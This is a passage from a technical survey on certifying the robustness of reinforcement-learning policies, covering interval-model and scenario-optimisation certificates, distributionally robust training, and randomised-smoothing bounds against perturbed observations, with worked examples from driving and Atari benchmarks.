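*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) builds the required set of environments from data. Its leading example is a drone that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles while the wind pushes it off course. In light wind the drone can take a short route between the obstacles, but a policy meant for all weather may need a longer route through open space. The wind conditions are the context, and their distribution is unknown, as are the transition probabilities under any particular conditions. The method uses only recorded flights from a sample of environments.

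The method divides the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set, and learns an interval model of each environment. For every transition, it calculates the proportion of times that action a in state s led to state s′ and puts a confidence interval around it. If 9,000 of 10,000 attempts led to s′, and the interval is allowed a one-in-a-million chance of missing the true probability, it runs from about 0.88 to 0.91. With 900 of 1,000 attempts, it runs from about 0.84 to 0.94. In the experiments, the allowed error probabilities for all the intervals in a verification model add up to one in 10,000, so each verification model contains its true environment with probability at least 0.9999.

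One policy then has to work in all the training environments, so the method merges their models into one. If the same transition has a probability between 0.88 and 0.91 in one environment and between 0.70 and 0.74 in another, the merged model allows any probability from 0.70 to 0.91. Solving the robust Bellman equation for the merged model gives the policy.

The certificate comes from the N environments in the verification set. For each one, the robust Bellman equation gives the policy's worst value in that environment's own interval model, and the lowest of these values is the certified level. Scenario optimisation, a theory of decisions based on sampled constraints, then bounds the risk that the policy's value in a new environment from the same distribution falls below that level.

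The calculation is easiest to follow if the N values are exact. With N = 300, the lowest sampled value can be above every value in the worst 1.5% of environments only if none of those environments is sampled. The probability of that is 0.985³⁰⁰, or about 1%. So, with 99% confidence, no more than about 1.5% of new environments fall below the lowest sampled value.

Some interval models may be wrong, meaning they don't contain their true environments. The chance that all 300 are right is guaranteed to be at least 0.9999³⁰⁰, about 97%, which is too low for a certificate with 99% confidence. The theorem of Schnitzer and colleagues allows a few models to be wrong and counts their environments as if the policy had performed below the certified level in them, which raises the risk bound to 2.7%.

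Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on six standard problems. They used 300 verification environments for each problem (150 for Firewire, a communication protocol) and up to a million recorded trajectories per environment. They then ran the policies in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the results for the best policy on each problem.

| Problem | States | Measure | True worst value in sample | Certified level | New environments that did worse |
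|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 4,096 | Probability of safe arrival | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.3% |
| Aircraft collision | 303 | Probability of safe arrival | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 411 | Probability of arrival | 0.785 | 0.777 | 0.4% |
| Betting game | 480 | Expected coins | 30.78 | 30.65 | 0.5% |
| Chain | 7 | Expected steps (fewer is better) | 127.2 | 128.0 | 0.2% |
| Firewire | 80,980 | Probability to be minimised | 0.195 | 0.197 | 0.4% |

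The measured rates stayed well below the certified risk, which was 5.5% for Firewire and 2.7% for the rest. A user can also discard the worst verification environments, which raises both the certified level and the risk. For the drone, discarding ten raised the risk bound to 7.5%, and 5.7% of new environments fell below the new level.

The certified levels are close to the true ones partly because the experiments used up to 300 million trajectories for one verification set. Schnitzer and colleagues also pooled the counts of transitions known to share a probability. A developer with a few thousand drives would have wider intervals and a lower certified level. Schnitzer's 2026 rollout-based certificate does not use interval models.

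The chain problem shows how merging can make a policy worse. An agent has to move along a line of states and returns to the start whenever a step fails. One action succeeds with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p varies between environments. A policy that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin succeeds half the time whatever p is, and needs 126 steps on average to reach an end six steps away. A policy trained directly on the sampled environments with robust meta reinforcement learning needed 127.2 steps in the worst of them, so it had probably learned something close to the coin toss. The policy from the merged intervals needed 485.4. The merged model treats the two actions' success probabilities as independent, so both can be low at once and the coin toss has no advantage.

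The ranking reversed on the semi-autonomous vehicle. The policy trained with merged intervals had a 0.785 probability of arrival, compared with 0.0002 for the one trained with meta reinforcement learning. The certificate for the failed policy was also accurate, at 0.0002.

### Robust policy optimisation from a single training environment

Interval models treat every state separately, which is impossible when the states are camera images. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of states with a small number of features. Its algorithm, DR-RPO, trains a policy in one environment to perform well in all environments near it.

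They assume that every next-state distribution is a mixture of d unknown factors:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) μ_d(s′),

where the weights φᵢ are known, non-negative and add up to 1. For a car, one factor might describe what happens when traffic flows freely and another what happens when it brakes. The uncertainty set lets each factor μᵢ move by a total variation distance of up to ρ, independently of the others. All states that use a factor share its error, so the set keeps some of the links that an (s, a)-rectangular set discards. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that a Bellman-type equation still works for sets built from factors, although, unlike s-rectangular sets, they require an assumption about the structure of the rewards.

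The algorithm finds the worst case with a formula. For next-state values V and radius ρ, the lowest possible average is the maximum, over a cap α, of

average of min(V, α) − ρ(α − lowest V).

In the example with values 10, 5 and 0, the best cap is α = 10, which gives 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 7. Gu and colleagues also assume a fail state, such as a crash, where the agent stays forever and earns no reward. The lowest V is then 0, so the algorithm doesn't have to search a huge state space for it. A linear regression on the features can then estimate the robust values from training episodes.

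DR-RPO also keeps the policy near a reference policy, such as an existing driver model known to be safe. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to π_ref(a | s) · exp(ηQ(s, a)), where Q is the estimated robust value of the action. A larger η allows a larger departure from the reference. During training, a bonus for rarely tried features encourages exploration.

The main theorem bounds how far the policies used over K training episodes fall short, on average, of the best robust policy. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes, and it grows with d and with the square of the episode length H. This rate relies on the mixture model, the fail state, and every policy exploring every feature to some minimum degree. A driving policy that never overtakes would violate the last condition if overtaking had its own feature.

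This guarantee concerns learning and does not give a minimum reward. If the best policy for the whole set earns 20 out of 100 in the worst case, the theorem guarantees only that training approaches 20. A certificate would also need a lower bound on the robust value of the final policy. The theorem's bound is also loose for short training runs. Gu and colleagues summarise its size as d²H²/√K, omitting constants and logarithms. In their simulated test, with d = 4, H = 3 and K = 100, that expression is 14.4, while no episode can earn more than 3.

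That test had five states, and the best first action in training was the opposite of the best one after a large change in the dynamics. Under large changes, DR-RPO performed better than methods that ignore robustness and about as well as an earlier robust algorithm. In a second test, a policy had to decide when to exercise a stock option. At each step, the price rose with probability 0.5 in training and with a probability between 0.15 and 0.85 in the test. DR-RPO again matched the earlier robust algorithm when the change was large. Its main advantage over that algorithm is that it can handle continuous actions, such as steering angles, for which searching for the single best action at each step is impractical.

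### A controller that keeps the system inside the set

Robust training takes the differences between environments as given, but an extra controller can reduce them. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) uses such a controller with a policy that learns from recordings of an expert instead of from reward. The resulting Distributionally Robust Imitation Policy (DRIP) has two layers.

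The upper layer deals with imperfect copying. A learned policy that deviates slightly from the expert drifts into states the expert never visited, where it copies even less well. Taylor Series Imitation Learning trains the policy to match the expert's actions along the recorded trajectories and how those actions would change if the state were slightly different. In a model of the system without disturbances, the gap between the policy's trajectory and the expert's then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories.

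The lower layer, an adaptive controller called ℒ₁-DRAC, compensates for differences between the model and the real system, such as gusts of wind or unmodelled friction, and requires no training data. A predictor uses the model to calculate where the system should be. At short intervals, the controller compares this with the measured state and estimates the unmodelled force that would explain the difference. It smooths the estimate with a filter and applies the opposite force.

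Gahlawat and colleagues measure the result by the expected distance between the real state and the expert's state at the worst moment of the run. By the triangle inequality, this is at most the distance between the expert's state and the learned policy's state in the model, plus the distance between that state and the real one. Each layer bounds one of these distances, and the total bound ρ is the sum of the two bounds. The controller also keeps the distribution of real states, at every moment, within a Wasserstein ball around the distribution that the model predicts. In robust training the ball is an assumption about the environment, whereas here the controller enforces it.

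The designer must instead know limits on how fast the unknown forces grow with the state, and smoothness constants for the policies. The expert's control must also make the system contracting, meaning that two runs from different starting points converge at a known rate. The combined bound compares the real system only with the recorded expert runs.

The bound also applies to states, but it implies a bound on reward if the reward at each moment depends on the state and changes by at most L per unit of distance. The expected reward is then never more than Lρ below the expert's, so the loss over H steps is at most HLρ. Because the controller corrects deviations before they accumulate, this bound grows in proportion to H, while the earlier bounds for changed dynamics grow with H².

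Gahlawat and colleagues tested the design on one simulated system with four state variables, using 20 expert trajectories for training and 100 test runs. The added disturbances made the system unstable under the imitation policy alone, but the gap stayed bounded when the controller was used. A controller can directly cancel only forces in directions where it can act. In this simulation it could act in all four directions, but a car cannot move sideways at will. The controller also cannot help a car respond to a tram, because the tram is not a disturbance to the car's own motion.

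### How large sets lead to timid policies

A larger set protects against more environments but lowers the guaranteed reward, and beyond some size the safest policy is to do nothing. Suppose crossing a junction gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01, while waiting gives 0. The average reward for crossing is 9.4. If the set allows a total variation distance of x, the worst-case average is 9.4 − 60x, which is negative once x exceeds 0.157. A car trained for any larger set never crosses, and its certificate guarantees a reward of 0.

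Total variation sets are weak here because they allow implausible transitions. With a radius of 0.01, the robust Bellman equation has to account for a 1% chance of jumping from any state, even an empty road, straight to the same crash that can halve the return under changed dynamics.

A better-shaped set restricts such jumps. A Wasserstein ball around the training dynamics limits the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves. If the crash state is 20 metres away and the radius is 0.1 metres, at most 0.005 of the probability can reach it in one step. Zhu and colleagues survey the use of these balls in robust training. Interval models have a similar effect because they fix in advance which transitions are possible.

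Linked sets also help, since they leave out impossible combinations such as the two bad junctions. They are difficult mostly in training. Schnitzer and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best memoryless policy for just two known environments is already NP-hard. Checking a finished policy in many sampled environments is much easier, because each check involves only one environment. Schnitzer and colleagues' certificates were therefore tight even where the merged model was loose, because the merged intervals influenced only the choice of policy, while the certificate used the narrow intervals of each separate environment.

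### Whether the real environment is in the set

A more serious objection is that the guarantee holds only for environments in the set, and robust training does not show that a real city is one of them. A common reply is to fit the set to data from the city. An interval model learned from enough drives there contains the city's transition probabilities with a stated confidence, provided that the model's states describe the city properly and the city's dynamics do not change.

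Fitted sets are least informative about rare events. If a dangerous transition never occurred in 10,000 attempts, the interval method still allows its probability to be as high as 0.25%, with the same one-in-a-million chance of error as before. Over 100 such steps, the worst case is a 22% chance of at least one occurrence. Reducing that chance to about 2% would take more than 100,000 attempts with no occurrences.

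Scenario optimisation relies on a sample from a distribution of environments rather than membership of a set, but the sample has to come from the right distribution. If it does not, the total variation distance between the two distributions must be added to the certified risk. With the 2.7% risk from the benchmarks and a distance of 0.2 between rural and city environments, the risk is only guaranteed to be at most 22.7%.

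Another option is not to fix the radius before training. Gu and colleagues study a version of their method that places no limit on how far the dynamics can change, but adds a penalty of σ to the worst-case calculation for each unit of total variation distance. In the example with values 10, 5 and 0, a penalty of σ = 10 leaves the worst case at 8, because no shift lowers the average by more than the penalty it adds. An environment at distance x then has a value of at least 8 − 10x, which is 7 at a distance of 0.1 and 5 at 0.3. Over an episode, the amount to subtract is σ times the expected sum of the distances at each step. One calculation therefore gives a guarantee for every distance, and the operator can see how quickly the guarantee weakens as the distance grows.

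The operator still has to judge how much the city differs from the training environments. Simulated environments can represent the city only to the extent that their designers anticipated its hazards. If none of 300 simulated environments has a tram, the interval models have no state in which a tram approaches, and widening the intervals does not add that state.

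## Certified reward when observations change: randomised smoothing

Many differences between training and deployment change only what the policy observes. For example, the lens may be dirty, a sensor may read slightly too high, or an attacker may tamper with the camera signal. The road, the traffic and the reward function stay the same. For such changes, a certificate can cover all observations within a given distance of the true ones. This distance is called the perturbation budget.

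The perturbation budget allows too many observations to check individually, and a neural network may produce very different outputs for two almost identical images. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems by adding random noise to each observation before the network receives it. The probability of every outcome then changes gradually as the observation changes, whatever the network computes. The proof needs only rollouts, whereas methods such as abstract interpretation require the network's weights.

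### How noise limits the effect of a changed observation

Suppose a car's policy decides whether to brake from a single measurement of the distance to the vehicle ahead. The software adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the measurement before passing it to the policy, which then decides correctly with probability p. If a fault raises the measurement by B before the noise is added, how far can p fall?

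Let z be the noisy reading minus the correct distance. Without the fault, z has a normal distribution around 0, and with the fault it has the same distribution around B. The probability density at z with the fault, divided by the density without it, is

exp((2Bz − B²) / 2σ²),

which increases with z. The fault takes the most probability away from low values of z. It therefore does the most damage to a policy that decides correctly for every z below some cutoff c and wrongly for every z above it. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, proves that no other policy with the same p fares worse.

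Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The cutoff has to satisfy Φ(c/σ) = p, so c = σΦ⁻¹(p). With the fault, the probability that z falls below c is Φ((c − B)/σ), and substituting c gives the guaranteed probability of a correct decision:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. A change of B = σ lowers the certified probability to Φ(0.645), or about 0.74, and a change of 2σ lowers it to Φ(−0.355), or about 0.36.

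| Success with noise only | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

The formula also holds for an image with thousands of pixels. Independent noise of equal strength on every pixel has the same distribution in every direction, so only the noise along the direction of the change matters. B is then the ℓ2 norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

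A general total variation bound would be weaker than the Gaussian formula. The total variation distance between the distributions of noisy observations before and after the change is 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1, which is 0.38 for B = σ, so the bound would guarantee a success rate of only 0.95 − 0.38 = 0.57. The Gaussian formula guarantees 0.74 because it uses the exact shape of both distributions.

### Why an episode is harder than one decision

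Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a certificate of this kind for image classifiers in 2019. A classifier gives one answer for one image, whereas a car receives thousands of images and each action affects what the later ones contain. One wrong turn of the wheel can take the car to a part of the road it would otherwise never have reached.

One way to certify the reward is to prove that no change to the observations within the budget alters any action, so the reward cannot change either. But this proof fails if any action could change, even if the change would not lower the reward.

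An adaptive attacker creates a further difficulty. Suppose the noise on one image happens to steer the car towards the kerb. An attacker who sees this can use much of the budget on the next image, and otherwise save it for later. The change to the second image then depends on the noise in the first. The classifier proof assumes that an attack only shifts the Gaussian distribution, but here the attack also changes the shape of the joint distribution of the two images. Adding noise to each observation and applying the classifier formula therefore does not give a valid proof for an episode.

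### Policy smoothing for a whole episode

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the same formula nevertheless holds. Their policy adds fresh Gaussian noise to each new observation and acts on the result. The attacker may change the observation at step t by a vector ε_t that depends on everything so far, as long as the whole episode stays within one budget:

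‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … ≤ B².

Let p be the probability that the episode succeeds without an attack, where success can be any yes-or-no outcome, such as a return above some threshold. Under every such attack, the probability of success is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The proof narrows the set of attackers to consider step by step. It can leave out attackers who act at random, because at least one of the random choices does at least as much damage as the average. It can also assume that the attacker uses the whole budget, since this does not reduce the worst-case damage.

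The remaining steps work backwards from the end of the episode. Suppose the attacker has a budget of r left at some step, and spends part of it now and the rest on the next observation. These two changes affect different observations, so, given everything that has happened so far, they are at right angles and their combined length is r. In the worst case, the episode succeeds if the noise falls on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the combined change. The probability of success then depends only on the length of the change, so a single change of length r at the present step does as much damage. Repeating the argument moves the whole budget to the first observation, where the attack shifts a Gaussian distribution by B.

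This means that no attack on any car can do more damage than a first-image attack does in the worst possible environment. On a real car, another attack may do more damage than attacking the first image. Kumar and colleagues describe a worst-case environment, a one-step game in which the reward depends on whether the first coordinate of the noisy observation is below a cutoff. The bound holds with equality there, so a tighter bound would need further assumptions about the environment or the policy.

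For a return with more than two possible values, the method applies the formula at every threshold. Suppose an episode earns 0, 50 or 100, with probability 0.99 of earning at least 50 and probability 0.90 of earning 100. The expected return is 50 × 0.99 + 50 × 0.90 = 94.5. At B = σ, the two probabilities fall to 0.91 and 0.61, which gives a certified return of about 76. In practice, the probabilities are estimated from rollouts. With 10,000 rollouts, a standard inequality guarantees that the estimates at all thresholds are within 0.014 of the true probabilities, with 95% confidence.

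The 300 rural routes would also support such a certificate, but only if the car had driven them with the noise added. If it completed all 300, then with 95% confidence its success rate under noise is at least 0.99, and its guaranteed success rate at B = σ is 0.91.

### Short games and long ones

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, using 10,000 episodes per certificate. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole, and in Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The other two were the Atari games Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road, and Pong, a form of table tennis, which they shortened to a single point.

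They also tested the policies against an attacker that saves its budget for moments when a wrong action would do a lot of damage, such as when the ball is close to the paddle. In Pong and CartPole, the certified reward of the smoothed policies against any attack was higher than the reward ordinary policies earned under this attack. The smoothed policies did much better under this attack than their certificates guaranteed. Either the certificates are loose for these games or the attack was weak, and the experiment cannot show which.

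The method failed on a full game of Pong, which continues until one player has scored 21 points. The points are nearly independent, so an attacker who spoils one hardly affects the next. But the certificate must also hold in the proof's worst case, an environment where one change can ruin all future reward. The attack budget needed to spoil the whole game grows with the square root of the number of points, but the noise that the policy can tolerate does not.

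A long drive has the same structure, because a mistake at one junction often has no effect on the next. A developer could certify each junction separately and add up the bounds on the probability of failure. If each of 20 junctions has a certified success rate of 0.99 from every state in which the car may arrive, the whole route succeeds with probability at least 0.80. Rollouts from a fixed starting distribution do not provide a certificate that covers all of these states.

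### Certified actions and a search over possible episodes

*CROP* ("Certifying Robust Policies"; Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the attacker a budget of ε for each observation instead of one budget for the whole episode. It presents three methods for policies that choose the action with the highest Q-value, which is the network's estimate of the return that will follow an action.

The simplest method certifies single actions. It averages the Q-values over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation and picks the action with the highest average. If q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best action and the runner-up, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the choice stays the same for every change smaller than

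r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

The formula works because σΦ⁻¹(q) changes by at most 1 for each unit of change in the observation. σΦ⁻¹(q₁) can fall by 1 while σΦ⁻¹(q₂) rises by 1, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2 per unit. With q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, r is about 0.29σ. In Pong, r was largest while the ball approached the agent's paddle, when one action was clearly better than the others, and small when the choice of action made no difference.

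CROP's global smoothing certifies the reward of an episode by adding noise once per step, as in policy smoothing. A change of ε in each of H observations has a combined length of ε√H. If this equals the noise's standard deviation σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack, because Φ(−1) = 0.16. Wu and colleagues also derive a bound on the average return, but at the same budget it subtracts about 80% of the range of possible returns, and they consider it too loose for practical use.

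Their proof for global smoothing does not cover attackers who adapt. Kumar and colleagues' theorem extends the percentile bound to these attackers. An attacker who can change each observation by at most ε has a total budget of at most B = ε√H over an episode of H steps, and substituting this B into their formula gives the same percentiles.

The per-step budget ε is small in long episodes. With H = 500, 10,000 rollouts give a bound on the median return at 95% confidence only for ε up to about 0.15σ. For larger ε, the required percentile is so low that even the worst of the 10,000 returns may lie above it.

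The third CROP method searches all the episodes that an attack could produce. At each state it calculates which actions an attacker with budget ε could force, tries each in a simulator, and continues from every resulting state. The lowest return among these episodes is the certified reward. If every certified radius r along the original episode is at least ε, the attacker cannot change any action, and the certificate equals the ordinary return. The algorithm then raises ε to the next value at which another action becomes possible and extends the search. If rewards are never negative, it can abandon a branch once the reward so far has reached the lowest total already found.

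This bound can be exact, but it requires a deterministic simulator that can return to earlier states, and it covers only one starting state. The number of episodes can also grow exponentially with the number of steps. With five actions at every step, ten steps allow almost ten million action sequences and 30 steps allow about 10²¹. Some searches by Wu and colleagues took four to five days.

Each state that an attack can affect has its own 5% chance of a sampling error, so the certificate as a whole has a confidence of only 0.95^N for N such states. This is 60% for 10 states and below 1% for 100. Reducing the error probability to 0.01% per state would give about 99% confidence for 100 states, and would widen the margin of error in each Q-value only from 1.2% to 2.1% of the value range.

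### CROP on Atari, CartPole and highway driving

Wu and colleagues applied CROP to policies from nine training methods. For Freeway and Pong, the observations were colour images with pixel values between 0 and 1. No training method was best everywhere:

| Task | Search length | Highest certified robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 200 steps | RadialRL, which trains against a bound on the worst-case loss |
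| Pong | 200 steps | SA-MDP, which penalises changes of action under small changes of input |
| CartPole | 10 steps | CARRL for much of the range of noise, with RadialRL sometimes better on reward |
| Highway | 10 steps | CARRL with little noise, RadialRL with more |

CARRL works at deployment instead of in training. It calculates the lowest Q-value each action could have if the observation changed slightly, then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. This is practical only when observations consist of few numbers.

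In Freeway, the certified rewards of the best policies were close to their actual rewards under attack. In Pong, the search produced a certified reward above zero only for small noise and small budgets. In CartPole, the certified reward equalled the reward under attack as long as the budget was moderate.

The Highway task is the closest to the driving example. The policy receives the positions and speeds of its own car and the nearest other vehicles, and chooses among changing lanes, speeding up, slowing down and carrying on. It earns more for driving fast, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding crashes. Under heavy smoothing noise, the certified rewards of RadialRL and CARRL were clearly below their rewards under attack, so either the attack was weak or the bound was loose.

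The certificate for Highway covers errors in the measured positions and speeds of the other vehicles, but not changes in how those vehicles drive. It also covers only ten steps, while a full-length episode has 30. Averaging over 10,000 noisy copies took 2 to 9 seconds per decision on the hardware used, which is too long for a car. Policy smoothing evaluates the network once per step, so it adds almost no delay.

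### Certificates from f-divergences

Policy smoothing bounds the probability of one outcome at a time. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average return directly. It starts from P, the distribution of whole episodes without an attack, and searches for the lowest average return under any distribution Q within a certain f-divergence of P.

An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the probability ratio q(x)/p(x) under P. Total variation and KL divergence both belong to this family. For Gaussian noise and ℓ2 budgets, Mu and colleagues use the hockey-stick divergence, which measures by how much Q exceeds λ times P. Its definition implies that

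failure rate under Q ≤ λ · failure rate under P + divergence.

With λ = 1, the divergence is the total variation distance. For a failure rate of 5% and B = σ, the bound on the failure rate is then 5% + 38% = 43%. With λ = 3.14, the divergence drops to about 0.10, and the bound becomes 3.14 × 5% + 10% ≈ 26%. This value of λ gives the tightest bound, which matches the 74% success rate from the Gaussian formula. Mu and colleagues tune λ in the same way.

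The set of distributions Q is infinite, but duality turns the search over Q into a maximisation over two numbers. For total variation, this maximisation reduces to the formula with a cap α that Gu and colleagues use for robust training, applied to returns instead of next-state values. Any choice of the two numbers gives a valid lower bound, so Mu and colleagues use 1,000 rollouts to find a choice that gives a high bound, then compute the certificate from 10,000 new rollouts at 99% confidence.

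To simplify the analysis, they place the attacker's entire budget in the first observation. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues justifies this restriction for ℓ2 budgets. It covers every yes-or-no outcome of the episode, which is enough to bound the hockey-stick divergence for every λ, even if the attacker adapts. The theorem also justifies the restriction for ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes, because the ℓ2 norm of a change is never larger than its ℓ1 norm.

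In CartPole and Freeway, Mu and colleagues obtained higher certified returns than policy smoothing, especially for larger budgets in Freeway. The difference narrowed as the noise increased. They attribute the improvement to using the returns instead of a list of thresholds. However, policy smoothing is already optimal when the exact distribution of returns is known. In a one-step game whose return falls steadily as the first coordinate of the noisy observation rises, a single shift by B lowers the probabilities at all thresholds to their bounds. Any valid improvement must therefore come from how a method handles a limited number of rollouts or thresholds.

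Mu and colleagues' framework also covers attacks on actions. The policy deliberately picks an action other than the best one with probability e at each step, and the attacker may alter a limited number of actions. This randomness limits the effect of an attack. In a simplified case with two actions and e = 0.1, one altered action can make any course of events at most 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely, so a failure rate of 1% rises to at most 9%. Two altered actions raise the limit to 81%. Mu and colleagues compute their bounds for CartPole with the Rényi divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions.

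### Certificates for a risk-averse return

An average return can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend the approach of Mu and colleagues to a measure that gives bad episodes more weight. For a return J and a negative number β, the exponential utility is

(1/β) ln E[exp(βJ)].

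For β close to 0, this is approximately the average return plus β/2 times the variance of the return, so more variable returns lower the utility. A more negative β means stronger aversion to risk.

Suppose a policy earns 1 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise. Its average return is 0.95, but its utility is 0.92 for β = −1 and 0.58 for β = −5. An attack with B = σ can reduce the probability of success to 0.74. The guaranteed utility is then 0.63 for β = −1 and 0.27 for β = −5. The same attack therefore lowers the guarantee more for an operator who cares about rare failures.

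Li and colleagues replace the return in the f-divergence calculation with exp(βJ) and solve the resulting problem in the same way. They assume the attacker changes only the initial observation, but the policy smoothing theorem extends the Gaussian bounds to attacks throughout the episode, as it does for the average return.

To find a training method that raises the certificate, they also trained policies with different values of β and certified each for both the average return and the risk-averse utility. The tasks were CartPole, a machine replacement problem and Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. Risk-averse training generally produced higher certified bounds than ordinary training, even for the average return, though mostly at larger budgets. Beyond a certain degree of risk aversion, the policies became so cautious that the bounds fell again, much as robust training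 over a large uncertainty set produces overly cautious policies.

The Lunar Lander experiment used noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and budgets up to 1. At a budget of 0.2, four times the standard deviation, even a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time is guaranteed to succeed only 18% of the time. For most of the budgets in this range, a sound bound must therefore be close to the lowest returns that the policy earns with noise. Risk-averse training raises these returns, which may explain why it helps most at large budgets.

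### How much noise to add

More noise allows a larger budget for the same B/σ, but it also makes the task harder. A policy can tolerate less noise when situations that require different actions look alike. Suppose the images of a street with and without a tram are a distance D apart. If both are equally likely, no policy can tell them apart from a single image with noise σ with a probability above Φ(D/2σ). Deciding correctly 99% of the time therefore requires D to be at least 4.7σ. The guaranteed probability of a correct decision falls to one half at B = D/2, because an attack of that size can change either image into the one halfway between them.

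Policies trained on clean observations usually tolerate little noise, so both Kumar and colleagues and Mu and colleagues add noise during training as well as at deployment. This is not always enough. In the CROP experiments on Freeway, policies trained normally or with slight Gaussian noise did best at about σ = 0.1 and lost much of their reward as the smoothing noise grew. Policies trained with RadialRL or the SA-MDP methods kept their usual reward even at σ = 4, four times the full range of a pixel.

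But more noise did not always improve the certificate, even for a policy that tolerated it. RadialRL's certified radius peaked at about 1.6 with σ = 1 and then declined, because heavy noise brings the average Q-values of different actions closer together. The best σ also depends on the budget ε. For ε = 0.001, one SA-MDP policy had a certified reward of 3 with σ = 0.005, but 1 with a much larger σ. For ε = 1.2, the RadialRL policy had a certified reward of 2 with σ = 0.75 and 1 with σ = 1.

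A large certified radius is weak evidence that a policy performs well. A policy that ignores its camera has an unlimited radius, because no change to the image can affect its actions. The certified reward is more informative because it also depends on how well the policy performs its task.

### Sensor errors and city streets

A norm budget suits small errors in a few measured quantities. Suppose a distance sensor drifts by 0.1 metres and the car takes 100 readings during a manoeuvre. The total change is 0.1 × √100 = 1 metre. If the policy succeeds 95% of the time with noise of σ = 1 metre, its guaranteed success rate with this drift is 74%. For 1,000 readings, the total change is 3.2 metres and the guarantee falls to 6%. Random measurement noise that was equally strong in training does not count towards the budget, because the rollouts already include it.

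Even faint changes to images are large in the ℓ2 norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening an 84 × 84 image by one of 255 grey levels changes it by 84/255 = 0.33. Over 100 images, about the length of one point in Pong, the ℓ2 norm of the whole change is 3.3. With σ = 1, this change, which nobody would notice, reduces the guaranteed success rate from 95% to 5%. A higher-resolution camera makes the norm larger, but the network may also tolerate more noise because it can average over more pixels.

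A pedestrian who covers 800 pixels and differs from the background by 0.3 on average changes a single image by 8.5. At σ = 1, the formula guarantees practically nothing for a change of that size. As in the tram example, a larger budget would not help, because a policy that behaves the same whether or not a pedestrian appears in the image cannot stop for pedestrians.

The certificate also assumes that the true state follows the training environment. For a policy trained on rural roads, it bounds the reward on those roads when the camera shows something false, such as a nonexistent pedestrian. The budget for observation changes does not cover driving in a city, where real pedestrians can step into the road and be hit.

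### Noise on a transformation of the image

For changes such as lighting, all pixels can share the same noise. Suppose the software draws one random number at the start of each route, from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ grey levels, and adds it to the brightness of every image on that route. A change in brightness of ten levels then counts as 10, however many pixels and images it affects. If every city route were ten levels darker than its rural counterpart but otherwise identical, a policy with a 99% success rate on rural routes at σ = 20 would be guaranteed a success rate of Φ(2.33 − 0.5), or about 97%, on city routes.

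This approach can also cover a shift between two distributions of routes. Let the distance between two routes be the change in brightness that turns one into the other, or infinity if no such change does. The Wasserstein distance W between the rural and city distributions is then the smallest average change in brightness that turns the rural routes into the city ones. A change of d levels lowers the success rate by at most 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1. This loss grows ever more slowly as d increases, so spreading the same average change unevenly over the routes cannot raise the limit on the average loss. The city success rate is therefore at least

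rural success rate with noise − (2Φ(W/2σ) − 1).

With W = 10 and σ = 20, the loss is at most 20 percentage points, and the guarantee is 79%. The bound is lower than 97% because it uses only the average change and allows some routes to be much darker than others. Unlike the Wasserstein bound based on smoothness, it requires no assumption about how quickly the policy's success rate falls, because the noise limits that rate.

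The method relies on changes that combine by addition, so that darkening an image by 10 levels and then brightening it by 30 is the same as brightening it by 20. This fails when pixels reach pure black or white. Similar noise could cover changes in colour balance or a small tilt of the camera, as long as the policy still drives well with that noise added.

Changing the brightness cannot add a pedestrian or a tram to an empty street. If some city routes contain trams and no rural routes do, W is infinite and the bound is useless for the city as a whole, but it can still apply to the routes without trams. If trams appear on 20% of city routes and the others meet the 79% guarantee, the city success rate is at least 0.8 × 79% = 63%, because we have to count every route with a tram as a failure.

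## Certificates computed from the network and a model of the environment

Randomised smoothing needs only rollouts, but an engineer who has the network's weights and a model of the environment can compute a certificate without adding noise. Both the network and the model are sequences of arithmetic operations, so a computer can apply them to ranges of values and calculate a range that must contain the return. The lower end of that range is the certificate. The input and intermediate ranges cover observations, actions and states, unlike those in interval Markov models, which cover transition probabilities.

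### Arithmetic on ranges

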